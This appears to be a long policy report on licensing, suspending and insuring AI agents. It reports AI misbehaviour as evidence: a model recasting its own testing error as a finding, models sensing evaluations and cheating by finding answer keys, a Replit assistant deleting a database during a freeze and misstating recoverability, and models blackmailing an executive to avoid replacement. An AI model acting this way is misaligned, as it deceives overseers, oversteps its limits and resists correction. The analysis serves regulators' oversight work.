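### Getting it right every time

A test-taker usually answers each exam question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests how AI models do when they have to be right repeatedly. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They come in groups of four versions of the same problem, with different names, layouts or details. The researchers ran each question six times on each of 18 models, then used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four versions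 correctly four times each, which takes sixteen right answers in a row.

For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated rate at which a model would get all sixteen questions right if every question were equally hard for it, so that its errors fell at random.

| Model | Right on one try | All sixteen right | All sixteen right if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
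| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on one try and by 29 points over sixteen tries. A licensing board that asked each question once would find the two fairly similar.

The models do much better than they would if their errors were random, because their errors cluster on particular questions. About half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. A regulator can find such a fault by testing for it and require the company to fix it.

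But a test reveals a failure only if it includes the version of a question that the model gets wrong. When one of the twelve best models failed anything in a group of four questions, it usually failed only one and solved the other three every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but had little trouble with the other three. A human exam relies on the assumption that an applicant who solves one problem can solve a nearly identical one. An insurance agent that switches policies correctly for a bakery, a florist and a butcher might still fail for a laundry.

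People and models also do badly on different tasks. Human testers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. An exam board that gave models the same questions it gives people would probably not test these two skills, even though Doctronic's chatbot asks patients for a photo of a pill bottle.

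The human testers scored 90.8% on the questions they tried, lower than the best models' score on one try, though the humans worked without calculators and answered only once. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent people are. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail at everyday tasks.

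### Work without an answer key

Much licensed work has no single right answer. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results as it would an employee's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

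One of the mistakes would worry a licensing board more than a wrong answer. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An examiner who read only the report might have missed the error.

By November the best score had risen to 82%, for Claude Fable 5.2, but none of the six models assessed in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This is evidence for a licensing board that two agents with similar exam scores can differ a lot at work. Epoch is a single employer grading against its own standard, so another employer might rank the models differently, and its tasks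 don't require a license.

Epoch had also dropped one task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This supports granting permission task by task, as the medical proposals would, instead of setting one pass mark for a whole profession.

An agent that does well in one place may do badly in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost. With better models and a second AI as its "CEO", the business later improved substantially in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Customers there had found ways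 to talk it into bad deals, a weakness that a test with cooperative customers would not have shown.

### Agents that can tell it is a test

People drive more carefully when they know they are taking a driving test. Examiners accept this because people can't easily fake a skill they lack, so the test still shows whether they can drive. AI models can often recognize tests too, which affects some exam results more than others.

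The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, the reasoning of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a check on whether the model behaves as intended) in nearly every case. Earlier, AISI had found that two models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognized the test.

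*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between how often a model does something in tests and how often it does so in real use. This difference can reverse the conclusion drawn from a test. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and passes because the safety limit is 10%. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common when nothing looks like a test, the real rate is 25%, and the model should have failed.

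An examiner has to report an agent's results on test-like and realistic cases separately, because a single average can hide a difference between them. Suppose one agent always follows the rules in cases that look like tests and never does in realistic ones, while another follows them half the time in both. If the examiner mixes the two kinds of cases in equal numbers and reports one average, both agents score 50%. Running more of the same tests would not reveal the difference.

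How much recognizing a test changes behavior is less clear:

- OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test. It then took more covert actions, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues.
- *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for AI that controls robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a test and 39% of the others. The study saw no systematic effect on outcomes, however. In one episode the model noted that the right answer to the test might be to refuse, then poured a hazardous liquid anyway.
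- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing such reasoning had small effects at most on the answers of open-weight models.

Anthropic's figures leave the same uncertainty. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company's auditors judged that the model had recognized a test and that this had affected a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much those choices changed or in which direction.

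An agent's ability to recognize that it is being tested is less of a problem for tests of knowledge. If an AI correctly diagnoses lupus in an exam, it can diagnose lupus, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent admits its mistakes or stays within its limits when a customer pressures it. Many of the reasons for suspending a professional's license concern conduct.

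Even a knowledge test can fail to measure what an agent knows if the agent finds the answers. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A passing result may therefore show only that the agent found a way around the test.

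### Testing agents more than any human

Supporters of licensing can reply that an agent can take far more exams than any person. A regulator could give it thousands of varied cases, repeat them after every update, and then check its real work continuously.

The arithmetic supports this reply. If an agent passes a run of independent cases without a failure, its highest plausible failure rate, at the usual 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of cases. After 500 clean purchases, the insurance agent could still be leaving a coverage gap in up to 0.6% of purchases. Over the 300,000 policies it handles in six weeks, that would be as many as 1,800 shops. After 30,000 clean purchases, the plausible maximum falls to one in 10,000, or about 30 shops. Even if all 250 supervised prescriptions in Utah's first phase were free of errors, the error rate could still be as high as about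 1.2%.

A company could run an agent through 30,000 simulated purchases before each weekly release, which no human applicant could do. That many trials can reveal rare errors, but using them to estimate how often the agent will fail in real use assumes that the simulated purchases resemble real ones and that the agent treats them the same way. Running more trials does little to help if the agent can tell it is being tested.

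Live monitoring does not depend on those assumptions. A common method is to have a second AI read the agent's actions and written reasoning, though AISI considers this kind of oversight increasingly difficult. Insurance allows a simpler check, because software can match every canceled policy with a new one within minutes. In medicine, the effects of a bad refill may take months to appear, so monitoring is slower and testing before release matters more.

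### What a credible test would need

A test that took these problems seriously would have four parts.

- Fresh cases. The regulator writes new cases for each round and keeps them secret, so that developers cannot train on them and agents cannot look up the answers. Kelly and colleagues hold back 432 of their 544 questions for this reason. The regulator should also mix in anonymous visits, like the one Pennsylvania's investigator paid to Emilie.
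- Consistency thresholds. The agent has to handle several versions of each case correctly, several times each. For errors that could kill someone, the regulator sets a maximum rate and requires enough clean cases to support it.
- Supervised practice. The agent serves a "residency" like the one proposed for medical AI. Supervisors need to include difficult customers, and a new setting needs its own trial period. The regulator can then compare the agent's conduct here with its conduct in the exam.
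- Reporting of errors. The company logs every decision, reports serious mistakes promptly and publishes its error rate. Reports from customers and insurers matter too, because an agent may describe its own mistake as a finding, as GPT-6 Astra did.

All four work when the company holds the license, because the test examines the product regardless of whose name is on the license. Utah already uses the last two and could add secret test cases and consistency thresholds to its contracts. A company can also promise not to release a version that has failed, and a regulator can fine it for breaking that promise.

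Some parts of a licensing test depend on the developer even if the agent holds the license. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need to see inside a model, because models can increasingly tell tests from real use and adapt their answers. An agent cannot grant that access, because the developer controls the model's weights. If a clinic rents a model from a developer that refuses examiners this access, the regulator needs to be able to refuse permission for that product. This is easiest if the developer, and not just the clinic or the agent, has agreed to the license conditions.

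## Whether suspension and revocation would work

A regulator that grants a license also has to be able to take it back. Taking it back can protect the public through incapacitation, which stops the harmful activity, as when an inspector grounds an unsafe airplane. The possibility of losing a license can also protect the public through deterrence, which makes license holders behave better beforehand because they want to keep it. The threat of being grounded can't change how an airplane flies, but it might make a pilot more careful. Much of the case for licensing an agent in its own name depends on whether the agent would respond to that threat as a pilot might.

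Driverless cars offer the best evidence on incapacitation, because California has taken some of them off the road.

### The permit behind a driverless car

In California, the manufacturer of a self-driving car holds a permit for its whole fleet, and the individual cars hold no license. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permit under the rules in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. To charge passengers, a company needs a second permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, as CPUC (2026) explained in a letter to the robotaxi company Waymo.

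The DMV tightened its rules in April 2026, and the conditions now resemble those for entering a profession:

- Practice: for ordinary-sized cars, the manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).
- Evidence: it submits a "safety case", a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.
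- Scope: it names the roads, weather and other conditions the car is designed for, known as the operational design domain. The car must be unable to drive itself anywhere else.
- Records: each car stores its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company keeps the data for three years.

The manufacturer needs new approval before it adds a type of road or an area, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Otherwise, the permit lasts until the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up.

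The permit also governs cars the manufacturer has sold, even though the cars hold no license. Buyers may use the self-driving system only while the manufacturer's permit is valid, and the manufacturer has to tell them if the California DMV suspends it.

### Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

By June 2026 the DMV had taken action against only two companies, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The first was Pony.ai, which lost its permit after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021. Investigators traced the crash to small rounding errors in the software.

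The second was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. At the time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On October 2, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

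On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, effective immediately. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both the cars' performance and misrepresentation by the company. Officials said the crash video Cruise had shown them stopped before the dragging. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country. It kept its permit to test with a safety driver but never regained the others, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

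One order incapacitated Cruise's whole fleet, and the state did not first have to work out which software version was at fault. People at Cruise made the misrepresentation, so no sanction aimed at the software could have dealt with it.

The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a permit without suspending it, by limiting a fleet's size, hours, area or types of road, or by requiring a human in the car. In November, it used this power to ban Waymo from freeways. Waymo had paused freeway rides after its cars drove into freeway construction zones in May, then updated its software and resumed in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

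On November 11 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. Waymo has no deadline for doing this.

Waymo's cars still drive on city streets, and the company reports more than half a million trips a week across all its markets. It also reports an injury crash rate 82% below that of human drivers. If that figure is right, a full suspension would have moved many passengers into more dangerous cars.

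The Waymo case also shows two limits of suspension. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo stopped them everywhere, but California could not have made it stop them outside the state. The second limit is that a regulator who lifts a suspension has to judge whether the system is now safe, which is as hard as judging it the first time. Waymo's fix seemed good enough in July but had failed by November.

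### Traffic tickets for a car with no driver

A human driver who collects enough tickets loses her license. Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance". The notice is addressed to the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior", according to an explanation quoted in the Miami Herald.

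The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. If it doesn't, it can lose its permit, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The California State Assembly paper points out two weaknesses. A notice carries no set penalty, and police do not have to send the DMV a copy after a traffic stop, so the state may rely on the company to report itself. A simple remedy would be to send every notice directly to the DMV and set a number of notices per million miles that triggers a review. Counting notices for each car, as the state does for human drivers, would make less sense because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistakes.

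### Suspending a whole model or a whole firm

California could narrow its order to freeways because Waymo runs one kind of service. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a government that withdraws the model stops all of them.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result of such interventions as licensing in practice. Customers lost access for nearly three weeks, whatever they were using the models for. Most could presumably switch to another model. Switching would be harder for a licensed agent, because a clinic whose AI had passed its tests on one model would have to run it on a model it hadn't been tested with or stop using it.

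Withdrawing a firm's license can do even more damage. Arthur Andersen, one of the five big accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, and its staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Because federal rules bar felons from auditing public companies, Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. The firm had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were wrong, but by then the firm had no audit practice left to restore.

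Prosecutors applied that lesson in 2005, when another big accounting firm, KPMG, admitted that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters. They agreed to defer the charges in return for $456 million and outside supervision. If a few AI companies come to supply the models that hospitals, insurers and banks run on, a regulator will be just as reluctant to close one of them, and the companies will know it. A threat to suspend one product is less severe, but the companies are more likely to believe it.

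### How ships and doctors come back

Suspending a license stops the holder from operating only if the holder cannot start again under another name. Shipowners have long tried to do this. Port officials in Europe and Canada pool their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, and in 2024 they detained ships after about 4% of inspections. A ship that is detained repeatedly and whose flag state has a poor record can be banned from the whole region, for at least three months the first time and longer after that. The owner cannot escape the ban by changing the flag, because the ship keeps its identification number.

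Some owners avoid those ports or use a false flag, claiming registration in a country that has not registered the ship. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group, counted more than 100 tankers that carried Russian oil under false flags in the first nine months of 2025. Estonia held one tanker, the Kiwala, for about two weeks that April after officials doubted its flag and found dozens of defects. In September French forces boarded the same ship off the French coast, now with the name Boracay and a claimed registration in Benin. Officials could recognize it by its identification number, but that had not kept it from leaving port.

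Doctors disciplined in one state can move to another and keep practicing. In 2018, MedPage Today and the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel found at least 500 doctors who had been disciplined or barred by one state's board but held a clean license in another state. Boards could have identified them through the National Practitioner Data Bank, but some had not checked it once in the previous year.

### Why re-entry is cheaper for an agent

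A suspended doctor who wants to keep practicing has to apply to a new board and move house. An AI agent is easier to set up again, because everything in it except the model usually fits in a few files. If a commissioner suspended the AI insurance agent that left a bakery without fire cover, its owner could form a new company, copy the files, open a new account with the same developer and be selling again within days. Changing a few sentences of the instructions would be enough to make the new agent look like a different product.

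The developer could still close the new account if it noticed. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer has no account to close and no other way to stop it. Revoking approval for such a model would leave every existing copy working.

| Suspended holder | What it changes to return | What can give it away | Who has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
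| Ship | Name, owner, flag | The permanent number on the ship | Ports and insurers |
| Doctor | State | Her name and her data bank record | The new state's board |
| Agent on a rented model | Company, account, product name | Its instructions and memory, if someone compares them | The developer |
| Agent on an open-weight model | Company, server, product name | Very little | Whoever it deals with |

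### Who could turn a suspended agent away

Ports matter because a cargo ship cannot deliver its cargo without them. An agent also needs things that only other businesses can provide, and those businesses could refuse to serve it.

- Banks and payment companies could refuse an agent whose registration a regulator has suspended, and they could check who owns the new company. They would catch agents that handle money but not one that gives bad medical advice for free.
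- App stores can remove a product from most phones in a day. When Apple and Google took TikTok out of their American stores in January 2025 to comply with a federal law, people who already had the app kept it. An agent that runs in a web browser does not need a store.
- Cloud providers can shut down servers. They usually can't see what a customer's software is doing, so somebody has to tell them which account to close.
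- Developers that rent out models are in the best position to recognize a returning agent, because its instructions pass through their systems. Comparing them would mean reading customers' data.

Arbel and colleagues think such chokepoints, especially access to American markets and computing power, can limit the flight to countries with lax rules that LoPucki feared.

The other party to the licensed act may be best placed to enforce a suspension. A pharmacy fills only valid prescriptions, and states generally forbid insurers to pay commissions to unlicensed sellers. If insurers had to check a register before accepting an agent's order, the renamed agent could not buy from any of them. Pharmacies and insurers have a reason to check because they have their own licenses to protect. This approach fails when the harmful act needs no other business. Any harm the chatbot Emilie did came from talking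 to users, and a suspended chatbot can keep talking wherever someone hosts it.

### Would an agent fear losing its license?

Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AIs something to lose. Under present law, they say, people may shut down or retrain an AI whenever they like, so a capable AI whose goals differ from ours has little to gain from restraint, and each side has reason to attack first. If the AI could own property and enforce contracts, it could expect years of profitable trade with people, which an attack would end.

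The threat of losing a valuable license would deter an agent from a violation if p × L were greater than G, where G is what the agent gains from the violation, p is the chance that a regulator catches it and revokes the license, and L is what the agent loses if that happens.

Suppose an agent keeps some of its earnings, and its license will bring it $200,000 over the next few years. A fraud would bring in $10,000 but carry a 10% chance of revocation. The expected loss is $20,000, so the fraud is unprofitable. If the agent can return under a new name for $5,000, the expected loss falls to $500 and the fraud becomes profitable. Copies also weaken the threat. If 10,000 instances share one goal and the $200,000, and the regulator suspends only the guilty instance, the group loses $20, for an expected loss of $2.

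Easy re-entry therefore undermines deterrence as well as incapacitation. The same calculation applies to the company that owns the agent, and companies can clearly make it. Advocates of licensing the agent itself need evidence that the agent makes it too.

Arbel and colleagues think suspension and revocation would work, because an agent that adjusts its plans to slow hardware or a missing tool should also adjust them to a legal penalty, as long as it knows about the penalty. They have built an online simulation where readers can change the legal incentives and watch how language models respond. The simulation can show that a model weighs a penalty when told about it, but a licensed agent would have to remember the penalty in the middle of a long task without being reminded.

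In 2025 a coding assistant on the platform Replit deleted a company's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It did so during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions to change nothing, and then wrongly told the user that the data could not be recovered. If a direct instruction did not stop it, the distant prospect of losing a license probably would not have either.

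Most of the failures that regulators have dealt with so far also look like mistakes rather than calculated risks. Waymo's cars presumably did not weigh the time saved against the risk of a ban before entering the construction zone. Threatening to suspend a car cannot make it better at recognizing lane closures, but threatening Waymo gives its engineers a reason to work on the problem. Deterring the agent itself could matter more when it finds a harmful strategy that works. Arbel and colleagues cite research in which AI trading agents, without being asked to, developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, pushing up a price in order to sell.

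There is also evidence that threatening an AI with a sanction can make it behave worse. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, models working for a fictional company learned from its emails that an executive planned to replace them, and that he was having an affair. Many tried to blackmail him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs of one version. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero. The researchers built the scenario to leave few other ways out, and the models are several generations old.

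Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because of the risk that models will resist shutdown. A regulator could make the same promise to a suspended agent. But an agent with little reason to resist suspension also has little reason to behave well to avoid it, so the promise would weaken the deterrence that was the reason for licensing the agent.

For now, a penalty changes an agent's behavior most reliably when people respond by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or withdrawing the product. A doctor remembers her suspension, but the next version of an agent will have no record of one unless its developer provides it.

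### Hearings and safe stops

In 1976 New York racing officials found a drug in a horse trained by John Barchi and suspended his license for 15 days without a hearing. State law presumed that a trainer was responsible for the condition of his horse. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing but had to hold one promptly afterward, which New York's law had not guaranteed.

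The DMV's rules for driverless cars follow this pattern. The department normally gives a manufacturer 30 days' notice and holds any hearing before the suspension starts, but if it finds an imminent hazard, it can suspend at once. The manufacturer then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The manufacturer has to show why the suspension should end, and its cars stay off the road in the meantime. The hearing officer is a DMV employee, which is a weakness, though Delaware's draft for AI-run companies would give an owner no right of appeal to a court.

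If an agent changes every week, the company could replace the faulty version three times in the 21 days before the hearing. The hearing would then have to cover whether the repair works as well as whether the suspension was justified. The company would need the regulator's test results and logs to argue its case.

An agent that held its own license could hardly prepare for a hearing while switched off. A regulator could let one copy run without tools or internet access so that it could answer questions and instruct a lawyer, but somebody would have to pay the lawyer. A company that holds the license can already answer questions, prepare for a hearing, and hire its own lawyer.

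The agent's customers may have no say in its suspension. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government cut off the home's public funding, even though they might have to move. Shops that rely on an insurance agent would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing before its suspension either.

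The suspension itself could also hurt them. If the commissioner switches off 10,000 instances at noon, some will have canceled an old policy and not yet bought the new one, which is how the bakery lost its cover. A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, had a similar effect on Waymo's cars, which stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly.

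California requires manufacturers of driverless cars to explain how their cars reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a controlled stop away from traffic. Since July, emergency officials have also been able to mark off an area electronically, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. A license for an AI agent could similarly require the agent to finish or undo any half-completed transaction when its license is suspended, and the company to pass on a regulator's order to every instance within minutes.

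### When to suspend the agent instead of the company

A regulator can usually either suspend one agent product, whoever runs it, or stop a company from using any agent for that kind of work.

Suspending the agent is better when the fault is in the product and the company has been honest about it, or when many companies use the same product. It is also better when the product is for sale, like Character.AI's chatbots, or when closing the company would hurt thousands of people who did nothing wrong, as it did at Andersen.

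The company should lose its permission when its people hid something, as the DMV said Cruise did, or when the fault is in how it tests everything it sells. The same applies if it brings a suspended agent back under a new name. A regulator can start by suspending the product and act against the company after a second or third suspension, much as European ports move from detaining a ship to banning it.

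Neither kind of order requires the agent to hold its own license. The commissioner can bar every company, as a condition of its permit, from running a suspended product, which is close to what California does for cars that a manufacturer has sold. An ownerless agent is the exception, because there is no company to hold the permit. Leibo and colleagues want such an agent to have a stable "address", such as a registration or a cryptographic identity, so that a sanction has something to attach to. A regulator could then cancel the registration, but that would matter only if businesses checked registrations.

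## Who would pay for the harm

Suspending an agent protects future customers but doesn't compensate the people it has already harmed. The baker whose fire policy the insurance agent canceled still needs money for a new bakery. If the agent held the license in its own name, she might be able to sue it as well as the company that sold it to her. But the company might instead avoid liability, leaving her with a claim against software that owns almost nothing.

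Who pays depends mostly on the liability shield, which protects a company's owners from its debts. The shield lets strangers invest in a business without watching its every decision. But when the business has little money, the people it harms go unpaid. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof", because a victim can win in court and still collect nothing.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out in the 1980s how being unable to pay for harm affects behavior. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* explains that liability deters only up to the value of what a court can seize. Telling a ten-year-old that a mistake will cost her $10 million may work no better than telling her it will cost $10,000, because she probably can't pay either amount.

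### A $10 million loss and a $40,000 precaution

Suppose a company forms a separate entity to hold the license of an agent that runs the cooling in other firms' warehouses. Each year the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruins $10 million worth of those firms' goods. The entity has $500,000. For $40,000 a year, the company could have a second system check every command, which would halve the risk.

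The check is worth buying. It cuts the expected harm from $100,000 a year to $50,000, so it saves $50,000 and costs $40,000.

If the goods spoil, however, the owner loses only the entity's $500,000. The owner's expected loss is therefore $5,000 a year without the check and $2,500 with it. An owner who cares only about money will not spend $40,000 to save $2,500, and the warehouse customers will recover 5% of their loss if the goods spoil.

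| Who bears the loss | Owner's yearly cost without the check | With the check | Saving | Does the owner buy it for $40,000? | Customers recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity with $500,000, shielded owner | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | No | $500,000 |
| Owner liable in full and able to pay | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Yes | $10 million |
| Compulsory insurance, priced to risk | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Yes | $10 million |
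| Compulsory insurance, one price for everyone | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | No | $10 million |

For simplicity, the premiums equal the expected loss. A real insurer would add its costs and profit.

Making the owner fully liable gives it a financial reason to buy the check only if it has at least $8 million to lose, since half a percent of $8 million is $40,000, the price of the check. An owner that is a shell company with $1 million would save only $5,000 by buying it.

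Insurance avoids that problem, but the policy has to be large enough. If a regulator required the $750,000 of coverage that interstate truckers must carry, the check would cut the premium by only $3,750. The insurer also has to know whether the owner bought the check. If it charges everyone the same, victims still get their money, but the premium gives owners no reason to be careful.

A regulator could instead require the entity to hold $8 million, but this would cost more for the same result. If the owner could earn five percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, the requirement would cost the owner $400,000 a year, while insurance with the check in place costs about $50,000. soniafpearson adds that setting capital requirements too high pushes business toward less regulated firms, as would happen if banks had to hold 80% capital.

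The shield also encourages owners to run agents that should not run at all. Suppose the warehouse agent earns $60,000 a year before any accidents and does $100,000 of expected harm. Even with the check, the total cost would be $90,000, so society would be better off without the agent. But the shielded owner expects accidents to cost them only $5,000 and keeps it running.

### Roman slaves and the Titanic

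Some supporters of licensing agents in their own name accept a cap on what victims can collect, and there are precedents for such a cap. Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind named their "digital peculium" after a Roman precedent.

A Roman slave could not own property, so the fund he traded with, called the peculium, legally belonged to his master. If the slave did not pay a supplier, the supplier could sue the master. The master owed at most what was in the fund, minus what the slave owed him, plus whatever he himself had gained from the deal.

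Roman law limited this cap. A master who had ordered the deal, or had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship, owed the whole debt. The peculium covered business debts but not injuries, so if a slave damaged someone's property, the master had to pay for the damage or hand over the slave. A company that puts an AI agent in charge of selling insurance looks much like a master who put a slave in charge of a shop, so the Roman precedent supports making the company pay in full.

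In 1851, Congress gave shipowners a liability cap that also covered accidents, to help American owners compete with foreign fleets. An owner who had no part in the fault and did not know of it could limit what it paid to the ship's value after the voyage plus the voyage's earnings.

The Titanic's British owner used this law after the ship sank in 1912. The lifeboats were all that remained of the ship, and together with the fares and freight they were worth about $92,000. Passengers, their families and cargo owners claimed more than $16 million. In 1914 the US Supreme Court held that a foreign owner could use the American cap, though British law, which based the limit on tonnage, would have allowed roughly $3 million. The claimants could still argue that the owner had known of the faults that led to the sinking. They settled for about $664,000, or about 4% of what they had claimed.

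The American cap on a shipowner's liability depended on the ship's value after the accident, so it was lowest when the ship sank. After a fire on the liner Morro Castle killed more than 130 people in 1934, Congress made owners of seagoing ships provide a further sum, based on tonnage, for deaths and injuries. An agent's own funds could fall short in the same way, because a fault serious enough to ruin its customers may also empty its accounts.

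One old defense of the cap on shipowners' liability was that an owner on land could not supervise a captain at sea. That defense is weaker for the owner of an AI agent, who may not be able to read every decision the agent makes but can record them all, set spending limits in advance and stop the agent from anywhere.

### Would Delaware's shield protect an owner?

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, who led the drafting of Delaware's bill for AI-run companies (AICs), told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC protects its owner as any limited liability company does. The Delaware General Assembly draft adds to that protection. If the AIC had adequate capital when the AI agent acted, a victim cannot make the owner pay merely by showing that the AIC was the owner's instrument or acted on the owner's behalf.

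Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor who writes about corporate law, questions whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection. Jenkins objects to the goal itself, asking why anyone would want an entity "designed to protect the owners of Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The draft's liability shield covers the AIC's debts but not the owner's own conduct. If the company that owns the AIC also built the agent, or chose one that it knew was unreliable, a victim could sue the company for its own carelessness.

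The capital test is vague as well. Besides the minimum that the Secretary of State sets, an AIC needs "sufficient capital for the businesses in which it is engaged". After the warehouse agent ruined $10 million of goods, the customers would argue that $500,000 had never been sufficient. If a court agreed, the owner would lose the extra protection when it was needed.

The draft also requires the owner to keep the AIC's assets above its debts, and creditors can enforce this duty. Once the warehouse customers won their case, the AIC would owe $10 million and hold $500,000. Read literally, the draft would then require the owner to put in more than $9.5 million. But another section protects the owner from having to pay the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The drafters presumably did not mean to remove that protection, but a court would have to decide which section applies.

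The owner also loses the shield for a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines to include cases where the person should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

Delaware's officials and drafters cite these same rules in answer to people who fear that the shield is too strong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez stress that the owner must keep the AIC funded and loses protection in cases of fraud. They also argue that an AIC gives victims "a defined target" for damages. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's AI committee, told a committee meeting in June that Morgan Stanley already lets AI agents onto stock trading platforms. He has also said that no clear party is accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong.

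Callahan's example supports his argument poorly, because a customer harmed by Morgan Stanley's own agent could sue Morgan Stanley. An AIC would help more when several firms were involved in an agent and each blamed the others. The customer could then sue the AIC without first finding out which firm was at fault.

How much she would collect depends on the minimum capital the state sets. An AIC does not have to hold more capital as it earns money. The owner or the agent can pay out profits at any time, as long as the AIC stays adequately capitalized. The capital rules also do not require insurance, which would be cheaper for the owner and usually better for victims.

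The plan's drafters cannot easily avoid a trade-off between protecting victims and attracting companies. The shield is supposed to draw companies into the trial, but the more strictly courts enforce the capital rules, the safer victims are and the less reason a company has to form an AIC instead of an ordinary company.

### A narrower shield for more independent agents

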